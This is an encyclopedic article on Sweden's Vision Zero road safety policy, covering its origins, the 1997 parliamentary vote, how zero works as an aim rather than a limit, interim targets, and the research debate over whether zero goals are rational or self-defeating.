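# Vision Zero: road safety policy with zero deaths as its goal

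## Where Vision Zero came from and what it says

Vision Zero is a road safety policy whose long-term goal is that nobody is killed or seriously injured in road traffic. Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, adopted it on 9 October 1997 on a proposal from the Social Democratic government, and it remains the basis of Swedish road safety work. The policy shifts final responsibility for safety to the bodies that shape the road system, such as road authorities and carmakers, though drivers, cyclists and pedestrians must still obey the traffic rules. Other countries and many cities have since adopted the same goal, sometimes under another name.

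### Road safety before 1997

For most of the twentieth century, road safety experts treated the accident as the problem and the driver as its cause. Accident investigators traced about 95% of crashes to something a road user had done, so the usual remedies were driving tests, safety campaigns and traffic police. As *The Vision Zero and its Consequences* (Belin, Johansson and colleagues, 1997) points out, Sweden's Road Traffic Ordinance likewise required every road user to show the attention and caution needed to avoid an accident, but placed no matching duty on road designers. The paper is an English extract from the ministry memorandum that grew into the Vision Zero bill, and all four authors worked for the road administration or the ministry.

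Railway and airline engineers, by contrast, started from the premise that no accident should cause serious injury, and they relied more on built-in safety than on careful passengers. In the early 1990s, Swedish commercial aviation had no deaths per billion kilometres travelled and the state railways had 0.07, compared with 5.8 for car drivers and 44.6 for pedestrians. Because these rates are per kilometre, heavier use of the roads cannot explain the gap. Yet according to Belin and colleagues, most Swedes still blamed poor road safety on individuals who could not or would not behave, and many opposed general measures such as lower speed limits.

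Parliament had set road safety goals in 1982 and confirmed them in 1988 and 1993. Under these goals, deaths and injuries were to fall continuously, with no end point, and the risk was to fall faster for pedestrians and cyclists than for motorists. Cost-benefit analysis largely determined how much to spend on each further reduction. This method values all of a project's effects in money and favours projects whose benefits exceed their costs. For a new road, the benefits include shorter journeys and fewer crashes, and the costs include construction, noise and exhaust fumes.

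To include deaths in the same calculation, economists give them a monetary value based on what people will pay to lower a small risk. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay 120 kronor for a measure that cuts their own chance of dying on the road by 1 in 100,000. On average the measure would prevent one death among them, and together they would pay 12 million kronor, which is then the value of a statistical life. It is called "statistical" because nobody knows in advance whose death the measure will prevent, and the value is not what anyone would pay to rescue a particular person.

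Swedish studies had also found a value of roughly 12 million kronor, in 1995 money. Analysts then added costs that people leave out when they answer such questions, including medical care and lost production, and arrived at 12.9 million kronor for a death, 2.4 million for an average serious injury and 140,000 for a slight one. With these values, a crash barrier that should prevent one death over its lifetime passes the test if it costs 10 million kronor, but not if it costs 15 million, unless it brings other benefits. A scheme that saves each driver two minutes can also rank above the barrier if enough drivers use the road.

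### How the policy arose

Claes Tingvall had worked on child car seats at the insurance company Folksam before he became director of traffic safety at the Swedish National Road Administration. In *Vision Zero*, a chapter of recollections published in 2023, he wrote that the policy began without a plan or even a well-developed idea. On 26 January 1995, when he was new in the post, the transport minister, Ines Uusmann, made her yearly visit to the administration and asked what Sweden's long-term target for road deaths should be. Tingvall said zero, as he had in 1989 when a consultant asked the same question about Folksam's child seats.

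Uusmann, who had a background in occupational health and safety, replied that she would like to hear more. Tingvall compared the roads to the workplace, where an employer may not trade employees' lives for output. That evening the director general told Tingvall that a director of traffic safety who talked about zero would not stay in the job long.

Tingvall had a reason to think that zero was more than a slogan. A little earlier, he had passed a meeting room where a researcher was presenting a study of roundabouts. The study found that roundabouts cut a car occupant's risk of death by more than 90% compared with ordinary junctions, but did little or nothing to reduce crashes with minor injuries. A road authority could evidently prevent deaths without preventing crashes. Later in 1995, he tested the idea at the annual road safety conference in Tylösand, dropping his planned talk and presenting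 zero deaths as the administration's policy. Nobody had consulted the regional directors, who were in the audience. They were upset, but a new director general, Jan Brandborn, protected him.

Trafikverket's *Origin and Background Vision Zero*, an official history from the agency that succeeded the road administration, gives a more orderly account. In autumn 1995 the government commissioned a set of inquiries, in which the police, the local authorities and the national road safety society took part. The minister led two large seminars, and 1996 became "Road Safety Year". The two accounts fit together reasonably well, with a chance opening followed by routine government work. However, the account of the exchange with the minister relies on the memory of one participant, who warned readers that his text was not objective. Lena Sandlin, who spoke for the Social Democrats when the bill reached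 parliament, said the work began when her party returned to office in 1994.

The inquiries led to a ministry memorandum, Ds 1997:13, early in 1997. Its main writer was Johan Lindberg, who co-wrote the English extract with three others. There was particular trouble over one sentence, which required those who provide the roads to come up with new solutions if road users failed to follow the rules. Tingvall remembered it as being in the draft on some days and gone on others, but it stayed in the final version. Most of the bodies the government consulted were positive. The sharpest objection came from VTI, the state's own transport research institute, which held that Vision Zero broke with the practice of weighing different qualities against each other and would use society's resources badly. The government went ahead with Bill 1996/97:137, "Vision Zero and the Traffic-Safe Society".

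### The vote of 9 October 1997

Some accounts call the vote unanimous, while Trafikverket writes of "a large majority". The minutes of Riksdagen (1997) show how both versions could arise. The chamber went through the transport committee's report item by item and counted votes on only two items. The Moderates, the main conservative party, lost the vote on the cost of owning heavier vehicles by 218 to 66, and the Greens lost the vote on the existing road safety goals by 271 to 15. Members settled a dispute over dangerous goods by a standing vote, and every other item passed without a vote.

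Both dissenting parties supported the vision in the debate. Birgitta Wistrand, for the Moderates, thought that setting such a goal was right and necessary for reaching it. Elisa Abascal Reyes, for the Greens, said that her party naturally backed it. It is therefore fair to call the parties' support for the goal of zero "unanimous", while "large majority" describes the counted votes on other points.

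Their objections concerned what would follow the bill. The government had said that it could not estimate the long-term cost, and Wistrand wanted it to start trying. She said that human life was beyond price, but that the policy still could not be allowed to have an unlimited cost. Abascal Reyes asked for interim targets, arguing that without them the vision might become empty words. Sandlin gave both much the same answer, that the bill set a direction and concrete proposals would follow.

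### What the goal includes and leaves out

The memorandum's goal is that eventually "no one" will be "killed or seriously injured" in road traffic. Parliament's transport committee (Trafikutskottet) later restated this goal in *Trafiksäkerhet m.m*, from the 1998/99 session, and added that the functioning of the road system is to be adapted to meet it. With this addition, the goal also places demands on roads, vehicles and speeds.

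Vision Zero's goal is narrower than its name suggests, because it excludes property damage and minor injuries, even though these can be expensive. Rebuilding a junction therefore counts as progress if deaths fall, even if more cars are damaged. The goal also covers only accidents, so it excludes cancers caused by vehicle emissions. Belin and colleagues cited an estimate that emissions caused cancer in several hundred Swedes a year, within about a factor of two of the number killed in crashes.

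Vision Zero sets no date for ending road deaths. The memorandum called it "neither possible nor particularly meaningful" to say when Sweden would reach zero, or at what cost. According to *Visions, Targets & Strategies* (1997), a newsletter of the European Transport Safety Council, it should be possible to cut deaths by a quarter to a third within ten years. Parliament then chose a more ambitious interim target of at least 50% fewer deaths by 2007 than in 1996, according to Trafikutskottet's *Trafiksäkerhet m.m* from the 1999/2000 session.

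"Serious injury" has been harder to define and measure than death. In the 1990s the statistics relied on police reports, which miss many casualties and contain little information about lasting harm. The apparent size of the problem depended heavily on the measure used. Belin and colleagues put the number of people injured each year at 60,000 to 80,000 and hospital admissions at 12,000 to 15,000, while about 200,000 Swedes reported chronic conditions from road traffic. The policy was meant to eliminate what Belin and colleagues called "the risk of chronic health impairment", and ETSC reported that the government planned a new health index to capture it.

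Swedish authorities now count an injury as serious if it leaves a permanent medical impairment of at least 1%, and they estimate the number of such injuries from hospital diagnoses. A neck injury that never quite heals can therefore count as serious, while a broken leg that heals completely may not.

### The four assumptions

The policy rests on four assumptions, and they are of different kinds.

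- The ethical claim is that it can never be acceptable for people to die or suffer serious injury when they use the roads.
- People make mistakes and always will, so the road system has to be built for them as they are.
- System designers carry the ultimate responsibility for how safe the system is.
- Technical solutions, in roads and vehicles, can solve most of the problem.

The term "system designers" comes from the Swedish debate. Sandlin told the Swedish parliament that it meant the public and private bodies responsible for designing and running the parts of the road system, such as roads, vehicles and transport services. She also included those in charge of supporting functions like driver training, policing, emergency care and traffic rules, so the term covers legislators too.

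An economist who weighs lives against travel time can accept some of these assumptions: that drivers err, that road authorities should be held responsible for their junctions and that barriers work better than campaigns. Only the ethical claim conflicts with cost-benefit analysis, and it did not replace that method. Regeringen's *Transportpolitik för en hållbar utveckling* (1998), the transport policy bill that followed five months after the vote, made economically efficient and sustainable transport the overall goal, with safe traffic as one goal beneath it. Vision Zero nevertheless soon became the overarching principle for all modes of transport, according to Trafikanalys' *Nystart för nollvisionen*, a later government brochure.

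### Related policies and the spread abroad

In July 1997 the Dutch transport ministry and the associations of local authorities agreed to start a programme called "sustainable safety", which, like Vision Zero, aims to design roads around human error. The programme was meant to help halve deaths and serious injuries by 2010. In *Hver ulykke er én for meget* (Trafikministeriet, 1997), Denmark's government rejected the idea that accidents are a necessary evil. The title means "every accident is one too many", whereas Vision Zero allows for accidents.

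Safe System, the common name for this family of policies, comes from Australia. Tingvall moved to Melbourne in 1998 and presented Vision Zero to the chief executive of Victoria's road administration, who hated it. Eric Howard, the administration's director of traffic safety, or someone on his staff, then came up with a less provocative name for the same ideas. Tingvall treats the two names as synonyms. In general use, Safe System is the broader term, and a country can adopt its design principles without promising zero deaths.

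Norway wrote Vision Zero into its national transport plan for 2002 to 2011. The European Commission followed in 2011, aiming to come close to zero road deaths by 2050. New York became the first American city to adopt the policy in 2014, London published its own plan in 2018, and New Zealand launched "Road to Zero" in 2019. Finland, Germany, Poland and Canada also have versions of it.

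## Zero as an aim rather than a pass-fail limit

In 1997, Parliament voted to declare traffic deaths unacceptable but let traffic continue, although people would plainly keep dying in it for years. This would be a contradiction if zero were a pass-fail limit, which allows an activity or product only if it meets a stated level of risk or harm. Zero is instead an aspirational goal in Vision Zero. It sets the direction of work and makes every shortfall a failure to be corrected, but it does not forbid traffic in the meantime.

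### Rules for how much safety to aim at

Engineers and regulators use simple rules to decide how much safety to aim for. Philosophers of risk call these rules "aspiration principles" and sort most of them into three groups. Acceptance principles separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, whatever benefits come with the risk. Weighing principles balance safety against other things people want, such as money and time. Vision Zero belongs to the third group, improvement principles, under which no risk above zero is fully satisfactory and safety work continues as long as improvement is possible.

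The simplest way to decide whether a risk is acceptable is to set a numerical limit. Some early risk analysts regarded any danger as acceptable if it gave a person less than a one-in-a-million chance of dying from it over a lifetime. But such a limit applies to each risk separately, and a thousand chemicals that all pass could together add up to a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. The limit also ignores the purpose of a risk. A hidden bomb with a one-in-a-billion chance of going off and killing a passer-by is far below the limit but still unacceptable, because it serves no purpose, while people willingly take at least as large a risk for an hour's drive.

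A limit can also be only as strict as the industries with the highest compliance costs can afford. In 1987 the American regulator of workplace safety limited benzene, which causes cancer, to one part per million in air, because a lower limit would have cost the petrochemical, coke and coal industries too much. Only 2.2% of the workers exposed to benzene worked in those industries. The same limit applied to the other 230,000 or so, although their employers could have afforded a stricter one.

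Cost-benefit analysis is the main principle for weighing safety against its cost. It recommends spending on safety up to the point where one more krona would bring less than a krona's worth of benefit. Whether lives belong in such a calculation is a separate dispute. Some deaths remain at this optimum, and an analyst who applies the principle has no reason to regard them as a failure.

Vision Zero most closely resembles three other improvement principles. One is "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA, which comes from radiation protection. During the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, the radiologist Robert Stone had to find a dose that workers could tolerate. He reported that there was no known safe level and proposed keeping doses as low as practically possible. The present wording dates from 1977 and allows for economic and social factors, so how low doses must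 be kept depends heavily on what counts as "reasonably" achievable.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive applies the principle only to a middle band of risks, roughly those that give a person between a one-in-a-million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying each year. Employers must reduce risks above this band whatever the cost, but they need do nothing about risks below it, even if reducing them would be cheap. The radiation experts Bo Lindell and Dan Beninson had objected to lower limits of this sort in 1981. They argued that if lowering a dose costs little, doing so is reasonable by definition, however small the dose already is.

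Best available technology is a rule used mostly for factory emissions. A company has to match the best equipment that exists, so the standard rises whenever an engineer invents something better. But some regulators take "available" to mean "affordable", so the market offers equipment "beyond" the best available technology.

Continuous improvement began in factory quality control and has had its greatest success in hospitals. People make many small changes, looking for the next one after each, and never treat the work as complete. Sweden's open-ended road safety goals of 1982 were much like this.

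Unlike ALARA and best available technology, Vision Zero has no qualifying word that a ministry could interpret loosely. It also describes a finished state, which continuous improvement does not, so planners can work out what a road network without deaths would look like and plan backwards from it. Officials can still narrow the definition of what has to be zero. Factories that dried their waste water and put the solids in a landfill have claimed "zero discharge". Sweden's official count of road deaths leaves out suicides and pedestrians who die in a fall, according to *Analysis of Road Safety Trends 2022* (Hurtig, Larsson and colleagues, 2023). This official yearly follow-up of road safety has separate targets for suicides and for serious injuries from falls.

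### Two orders of goal and compromise

Every government compromises on safety because it has other uses for its money, but governments differ in whether they do so before or after they set the goal.

In employment policy, the compromise comes before the target is set. A finance ministry would like nobody to be out of work, but its target is the reduction in unemployment that is compatible with its other economic goals. If it meets that target, it has succeeded, though many people still have no job.

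For manslaughter, governments start with the goal that nobody kills anybody. No police force aims for at most ten killings in its district next year, and no government asks its economists for the optimal number. Politicians compromise later, when they decide how many officers to pay for, but nobody considers the resulting number of killings the right one. Workplace safety agencies likewise try to reduce fatal accidents as far as possible. Vision Zero changed the goal for road deaths from the kind governments set for unemployment to the kind they set for manslaughter.

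Both kinds of goal can occur in the same policy field. Regulators who want no fatal accidents at work may still set chemical limits after a compromise with industry, as they did with benzene. Whether the goal or the compromise comes first also does not determine how much a government spends, since a country can condemn every killing and employ very few police. The order does affect how officials regard the remaining deaths. If the compromise came first, they see those deaths as part of the level they chose, whereas if the goal came first, they see them as a shortfall and the compromise as temporary, to be replaced as soon as something better is possible.

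Because zero is an aim rather than a pass-fail limit, the complaint that Vision Zero puts safety above everything else is also mistaken. If it did, Sweden would have had to stop all traffic in October 1997 and allow back only traffic that could not kill anyone.

### Zeros that forbid

Some laws do treat zero as a limit. Under the Delaney Clause, passed by Congress in 1958 and now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, no food additive counts as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval of the dye Red No. 3 under a matching clause for colourings because high doses had caused cancer in male rats, even though the mechanism does not occur in humans and the evidence did not point to a risk for people (FDA, 2025).

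The US Customs Service applied zero as a pass-fail limit in its "zero tolerance" campaign, which began in 1988 and let agents seize any vessel on which they found any amount of drugs. That May, in San Diego, they seized the *Atlantis II*, a research ship of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, over a trace of marijuana in a crewman's shaving kit. In March 1989, agents in Honolulu seized the *Thomas Washington*, a navy-owned ship operated by the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, after finding 4.5 grams of marijuana in a crewman's berth. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Scripps Research Vessel Seized as Tiny Amount of Pot Is Found*, the captain had searched the ship before it docked, and everyone who sailed on it had to sign a document acknowledging the ban on drugs.

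By then Customs was already backing down. Its commissioner, William von Raab, who had started the campaign, said in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Eases Rule on Drug-Linked Ship Seizures*, "We need to focus more on culpability." His officials agreed to return the $80 million *Atlantis II* because its owner had not known about the marijuana. The government later stopped seizing fishing boats over personal-use amounts of drugs. By March 1989, Customs had seized 17 boats in its western region and returned all but two.

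A flat ban on a dye does little harm, since a baker can colour a cake with something else. But a shipowner cannot guarantee what thirty people have in their luggage, and holding the ship hurts people who did nothing wrong. Officials who set a limit of zero in a case like the ship's must either enforce it even when the result is absurd or add exceptions until the limit is no longer zero. Roads are more like the ship than the dye, because no authority can guarantee that nobody will die on a road, and closing it would cut off everyone who lives along it.

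### One road under each rule

An invented example shows how much the rules differ. A two-lane country road is 20 kilometres long, has a speed limit of 90 km/h and carries 4,000 cars a day, each with one person in it. Four people have died there in head-on collisions in ten years. If nothing changes, the road authority can expect twelve more such deaths over the next thirty years.

The authority has three measures to choose from. A death is valued at 12.9 million kronor, the Swedish value from the 1990s, and an hour of driving time at 100 kronor. The calculations leave out injuries, other crashes and interest.

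| Measure | Cost over 30 years | Deaths prevented | Value of preventing them | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumble strip along the centre line | 6 million kronor | 1.2 | 15 million | 5 million |
| Speed limit of 80 km/h | 122 million (100 seconds more per trip) | 3 | 39 million | 41 million |
| Wider road with a median barrier | 200 million | 9.6 | 124 million | 21 million |

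The barrier's assumed effect, 80% fewer deaths, is about what Sweden has achieved on real roads of this kind.

Under a pass-fail limit of zero deaths, the authority would have to close the road. Adding a barrier would not allow the authority to reopen it, because 0.8 deaths would still be expected every ten years, which means a 55% chance of at least one. If the limit applied only to past deaths, dangerous roads could also pass by luck, because a road that averages one death a decade will have none in about 37% of decades.

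The road carries 1.46 million trips a year and has 0.4 deaths a year, or one death for every 3.65 million trips. A commuter who drives it 500 times a year therefore has a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 7,300. If the numerical limit on that risk is 1 in 1,000, the road passes and the authority doesn't have to do anything. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, the authority has to cut the risk by 27%. The rumble strip and the lower speed limit would together be enough, and the authority could then stop, although there would still be nearly three deaths a decade.

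Under cost-benefit analysis, the authority would lay the rumble strip, which costs 6 million kronor and prevents deaths valued at 15 million. It would reject the lower speed limit and the barrier because each costs more than its benefits are worth. It would not revisit these decisions until one of the figures changed.

**As low as reasonably achievable.** The commuter's risk falls within the British middle band, so the authority must take every reasonable measure. The rumble strip clearly qualifies, but two competent engineers could disagree about the barrier. If "reasonable" means that benefits exceed costs, the result is the same as in cost-benefit analysis. If the authority may refuse only when the cost is far out of proportion to the benefit, it will probably have to build the barrier, because the cost of 200 million is only 1.6 times the benefit of 124 million.

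Under a "best available technology" standard, the authority would build the barrier, even on a road where nobody had died, unless it took "available" to mean affordable. Under continuous improvement, it might lay the strip this year and look for another improvement next year, without deciding what the finished road should look like.

Under Vision Zero, the road stays open, and the four deaths count as a fault in it. The authority has to plan for a road on which a driver who drifts over the centre line survives, which requires either a barrier or a speed at which people survive a head-on crash. If it does not have the 200 million kronor for a barrier, it can start with the rumble strip, which prevents more deaths per krona. It may also lower the speed limit while it waits. But it cannot treat the road as finished. It has to record the missing barrier as an outstanding fault, give the reason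 for the delay and reconsider the barrier when the budget grows or barriers become cheaper. Some risk would remain even with a barrier, and the authority would still have to work on removing it.

In the first year, though, an authority that follows Vision Zero and one that follows cost-benefit analysis may make the same choice and lay one rumble strip for 6 million kronor.

### What interim targets add

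Nobody can work out from an aim without a date whether a barrier should be built in five years or in fifty. An interim target adds a date and a number. In 2020 the Swedish government set a target of no more than 133 road deaths in 2030, half the yearly average of 266 for 2017–2019.

Analysts can compare each year's deaths with the path needed to reach the target. On that path, which falls by about 5.6% a year from 2018, there would be at most 211 deaths in 2022. The actual number was 227, so the authorities knew eight years before the deadline that they were behind.

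Chance alone can change the yearly number of deaths by as much as 15%, according to Hurtig and colleagues. They therefore also track conditions with an established link to deaths and injuries, each with a target for 2030. For example, on national roads with speed limits of 90 to 120 km/h, 85% of traffic in 2020 was on stretches with a median barrier, and the target is 96%. The share of traffic on national roads that keeps to the speed limit has to rise from 49% to 80%. Under targets like these, the missing barrier on the invented road would be part of a shortfall that somebody has to make up by a set year.

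Planners set the levels by working backwards. They first described a road system with almost no deaths in 2050, then a 2030 system that would meet the target and be a step towards the 2050 one. According to slides from the Swedish Transport Administration, analysts forecast the number of deaths from the measures already planned. If the forecast is above the target, they raise the pace or level of the measures until the forecast meets it. The target thus determines how much to do, whereas planners using cost-benefit analysis would decide this measure by measure.

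The Swedish Transport Administration also uses the target as an argument. In a list of initiatives, it said that more roads need a barrier between opposing lanes if Sweden is to reach the 2030 target, and that the instructions for infrastructure planning should make this clear. The latest national action plan, from May 2026, involves around 40 organisations and contains more than 300 measures, but SAFER (2026), one of the contributors, reported that progress was too slow to meet the 2030 targets.

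An interim target above zero brings back a difficulty that a goal of zero avoids, because it implies that some deaths or injuries are acceptable. Emmit Nelson, who chaired a task force on accidents in the American construction industry, illustrated this in 1996 with an imaginary company of 100 employees. The company had five serious injuries one year, and its owner set a goal of only two for the next. Nelson argued that until the company reached two, all 100 employees would think the goal allowed them to be one of the injured. By the same reasoning, the Swedish government has accepted 133 road deaths in 2030 by setting that number as its interim target.

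Defenders of interim targets can reply that 133 deaths is a step towards a lower number and that nobody may treat it as final. This is fair as long as a stricter target replaces each one that expires. If a government stopped setting new targets, 133 would become an ordinary goal that starts from compromise.

### Whether an aim that forbids nothing is empty

The sceptic's strongest evidence is that both authorities lay the rumble strip in the first year. If Vision Zero permits the same decisions as the method it was supposed to replace, it may be only a solemn way of describing them. The Norwegian researcher Beate Elvebakk argued in 2005 that wanting to reduce serious accidents as much as possible is not necessarily very different from wanting to eradicate them, since "either way, the best one can do is one's best".

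The American economist Glenn Blomquist had made a related complaint in 1988 about the federal agency for vehicle safety. The agency wanted a more aggressive policy to reduce deaths whether deaths were rising or falling. An aim that leads to the same advice in both cases is a poor guide to how much to do.

Defenders of Vision Zero can answer that the aim changes who must justify what. Under cost-benefit analysis, an engineer who wants the barrier on the invented road has to show that it is worth 200 million kronor, and cannot. Under Vision Zero, the engineer has to show only that people can die there in head-on collisions and that a barrier would prevent most of those deaths. The finance director then has to explain why the authority is not building it yet. The explanation may be good, for instance that the money is going to a worse road, but the director will have to give it again next year.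 A rule of thumb among safety managers applies here, which is to make only decisions they could still defend after an accident.

Claes Tingvall set out a stricter version in 1997. He argued that if a new road, car design or rule could save lives, the authorities must always take the opportunity, unless some other action would bring the same safety benefit more cost-effectively. On the invented road, the authority would have to build the barrier even though it costs more than 12.9 million kronor for each death prevented, because neither of the other measures prevents as many deaths. The rule constrains authorities by excluding a whole class of reasons for not acting, but Swedish governments have followed it less strictly than Tingvall stated it.

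For example, Hurtig and colleagues counted more median barriers and speed limits that match each road's safety standard among the most important conditions for meeting the 2030 target. The authorities had planned to finish reviewing the limits by 2025, but by 2023 they expected the review to take until 2030 and intended to give more weight to mobility. In 2021 and 2022 they adapted no speed limits to road standards and put median barriers on 140 kilometres of road. Vision Zero did not prevent any of this, but because of it the state's own analysts reported the delay as a shortfall against a required level. A cost-benefit report could have presented the same delay as a reasonable balance between safety and travel time.

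The value of that depends on whether anyone can demand the justification and act on a bad one. Otherwise the authority can keep postponing a measure until the delay amounts to a refusal. On the invented road, postponing a barrier for thirty years leads to the same 9.6 deaths as refusing it outright.

A pass-fail limit has an advantage here. If the limit were 1 in 10,000, the commuter with a risk of 1 in 7,300 could cite it and demand action, but Vision Zero gives the commuter no such claim. Radiation protection uses both kinds of rule. It requires doses to be as low as reasonably achievable and also limits the dose any one person may receive. Road traffic has firm limits on alcohol and speed, but these bind drivers, and Vision Zero does not limit how much risk the road authority may leave in place.

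## Whether a goal that may never be reached can guide action

When the Swedish government asked public bodies to comment on Vision Zero in 1997, the county council of Jämtland and the municipality of Täby called it unrealistic because of the money and administration it would require. In 2005 the transport research institute VTI published interviews with 20 local politicians responsible for road safety. Most of them thought the goal important but unrealistic. A few saw no point in a vision that nobody could achieve, while others still considered it the only morally acceptable goal.

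### The charge of irrationality

The objection to Vision Zero has two premises. The first is that governments should set only attainable goals, because an unattainable goal neither helps officials choose between measures nor motivates them to act. The second is that zero deaths and serious injuries on the roads is unattainable. If both are true, it makes no sense for a government to aim at zero.

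Standard management advice is that goals should be attainable. Under the SMART checklist, for example, goals should be specific, measurable, attainable, relevant and time-bound. In a 2012 attack on zero goals in mining and construction, Robert Long wrote that absolute goals break the first rule of the psychology of goal-setting, even if managers excuse them as aspirations.

Morgan, a critic of the policy in the Australian state of Victoria, concluded in 2018 from case studies in six areas that 25% to 30% of fatal and serious crashes would probably never go away, even with widespread automatic braking and lower speed limits in towns. He cited no publication with the details, so nobody can check the figure. But even if he is right, the other 70% to 75% could be prevented, and a government could work towards zero for a long time before it reached that limit.

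Most defenders therefore concede that zero may be unattainable but deny that a goal must be attainable. In *Utopian Goals*, Edvardsson Björnberg (2008) gives a "cautious defense" of such goals against the objections that they are too imprecise, too far-reaching to guide action, counterproductive and morally objectionable.

### Four criteria for a useful goal

Decision theorists usually take goals as given and look for the best means of achieving them. On that view, no goal is irrational in itself. In *When is a goal rational?*, Edvardsson and Hansson (2005) reasoned that since people set goals in order to achieve them, a goal is rational if setting it helps to bring about the result. For that, it should be precise, evaluable, approachable and motivating, all of which are matters of degree.

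The four criteria differ from the SMART checklist in requiring that a goal be "approachable", meaning that people can get closer to it even if they can never reach it. In *Rational policy goals*, Rosencrantz (2006) applies all four criteria to Vision Zero and compares it with liberty and justice, which also seem unrealistic as end states but still guide what people do.

Precision has three parts: the direction of change, the degree and the date. Sweden's successive goals differ in how many of these they include.

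| Goal | Direction | Degree | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries should fall continuously (1982) | Yes | No | No |
| Nobody is killed or seriously injured (1997) | Yes | Yes | No |
| At most 133 deaths in 2030 (interim target) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Rosencrantz saw a risk of stagnation because Vision Zero has no deadline, and it is never too late to meet a goal without one. Interim targets have deadlines, but a government that misses a target can replace it with an easier one without contradicting Vision Zero. Sweden's first interim target was to cut annual road deaths from 540 to 270 by 2007, but there were still 440 in 2005. The next target, 220 deaths by 2020, gave the authorities thirteen more years to get 50 deaths below the first target.

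Progress toward Vision Zero is easy to evaluate for deaths, but the goal also covers serious injuries and does not set how many of them count as much as one death. By 2006, deaths had fallen since the vote, while serious injuries had returned to about their level at the time of the vote after years well above it. Nobody could tell from the goal alone whether Sweden had come closer to it.

Analysts could borrow weights from cost-benefit analysis. At the Swedish monetary values of the 1990s, one death weighs as much as 5.4 serious injuries. A year with 100 fewer deaths and 600 more serious injuries would then count as a setback. But people who support Vision Zero because they object to pricing lives would be using those prices to measure its progress.

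Approachability is the easiest criterion for Vision Zero to meet, because there are many ways to make roads safer. It was harder to judge whether the goal motivates people. Rosencrantz cited psychological research in which people did not try to meet a standard when their performance fell far short of it, but left open whether this applied to Vision Zero.

Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson (2007) concluded in *Vision Zero – Is it irrational?* that Vision Zero is not irrational by these criteria. Two of the three had devised the criteria, though for goals in general. The conclusion is modest, since Rosencrantz had found that Vision Zero meets the four criteria "at least minimally", and a goal of halving deaths by a given year would also meet them. Because the criteria have no agreed weights, they can rank two goals only if one does at least as well as the other on all four. Meeting the criteria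 counters the charge of irrationality but does not show that a goal of zero works better than a less ambitious one.

### Evidence on ambitious targets

In 1990 and again in 2002, the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reviewed the experiments on goal-setting. People with precise and difficult goals usually did better than people told to do their best, and harder goals led to more effort. This held only if people were able to reach the goal and were committed to it.

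Vision Zero may not meet the condition about ability, since its critics say that nobody can reach zero. Without a date, the goal is also somewhat like "do your best", which is close to Elvebakk's complaint. The experiments therefore support a demanding interim target better than they support zero itself. But they also suggest that people who do not yet know how to do a task may do better with a goal of learning how than with a goal for results, and the same could be true of a country new to road safety work.

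Most of this research was about individuals, and there is much less evidence about public bodies. The road safety researcher Rune Elvik compared Norway's counties over 1982–1985 and 1986–1989. Counties with numerical targets reduced their accident rate per kilometre more than counties that stated their targets only in words, and those with highly ambitious numerical targets reduced it most.

In *Association between setting quantified road safety targets and road fatality reduction* (2006), Wong and colleagues compared road deaths before and after 14 countries set numerical targets between 1981 and 1999, using a group of other countries as a comparison for each one. Deaths fell in most of the 14, and overall, setting a target was appreciably associated with a reduction in deaths.

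The paper contained an error in the test used to select countries for comparison. Allsop, Sze and Wong corrected it in *An update on the association between setting quantified road safety targets* (2011) and concluded that the main message still held, although some of the estimates changed.

*Effectiveness of Targets for Road Safety* (2020), a more recent study by the consultancy WSP for the British transport department, found that countries with a target had cut deaths by 23% since 2010 and countries without one by 12%. The two groups had performed similarly before then. The group without targets contained only four countries, and they had little in common. Switzerland had one of the largest reductions anywhere, while Canada and Israel did worse than average. In Britain, deaths fell by 43% in the decade to 2010, when the government let its targets lapse, and then rose by 1%.

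None of these comparisons can show that the targets caused the improvement. A government that cares enough to set a target will probably also build barriers, tighten laws and pay for more policing. Wong and Sze, in *Is the effect of quantified road safety targets sustainable?*, acknowledge that the targets themselves may not have caused the fall in deaths, and treat targets as a sign of commitment. A government may also set a target after an unusually bad year, when deaths would probably have fallen anyway. Comparison countries help to account for trends that all countries share, such as safer cars, but not for either of these problems. WSP likewise concluded that nobody can say whether targets alone have any effect.

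The evidence that countries tend to miss ambitious targets is firmer. Sze, Wong and Lee, in *The Likelihood of Achieving Quantified Road Safety Targets*, analysed 55 targets that 29 countries set between 1981 and 2009. The average target was a 34% cut in deaths over nine years, or about 4.5% a year. For targets at or above that pace, the odds of success were 0.11 times the odds for slower ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.46. If a slower target had a 50% chance of success, a faster one would have a chance of about 10%. Sweden's target for 2030, at about 5.6% a year, is in the faster group.

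However, a country that misses an ambitious target can still reduce deaths more than one that meets a modest target. If one country aims to cut deaths by 50% and manages 35%, while another aims for 20% and manages 25%, Sze and colleagues would count the first as a failure and the second as a success. Their result is a reason to expect missed targets, but it isn't a reason to set low ones unless missing targets makes governments give up, which the study did not measure.

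All of these studies also concerned numerical targets with dates. They did not compare countries that have a long-term goal of zero deaths with countries that have the same interim targets but no such goal, so they do not show what the goal of zero adds.

### The case that zero defeats itself

A goal is self-defeating if pursuing it makes achieving it less likely. Most of the evidence for the claim that zero goals are self-defeating comes from workplace "zero harm" programmes, which aim to eliminate injuries among a company's employees. Large British building contractors advertise such programmes on their hoardings and websites.

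Long argued that unachievable goals make workers frustrated and cynical, and that talk of zero prepares them for failure. According to *Exploring 'Zero Target' safety programmes in the UK construction industry* (Sherratt, 2014), zero-target programmes may strengthen some workers' commitment to safety, but others may feel detached because they think zero is unattainable in a high-risk industry.

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker was more concerned about how people distort injury figures. If a crew gets a bonus for every month without an injury, a worker who cuts a hand has a reason to bandage it in the van and tell nobody, and the foreman has a reason not to ask. The company's figures improve, but its managers never hear about the unguarded blade that caused the cut. Dekker added that treating each injury as a shameful lapse stigmatises the people who get hurt. In 2016 he and Pitzer argued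 that a record close to zero can also give managers "a sense of invulnerability", so that they keep outdated practices until a fatal accident surprises them.

Marriott similarly argues in *Zero Paradox* that companies with a zero philosophy count injuries when they should be managing risks. Because minor injuries are far more common than deaths, a company can lower its injury total by preventing sprains and cuts without reducing its workers' risk of being crushed.

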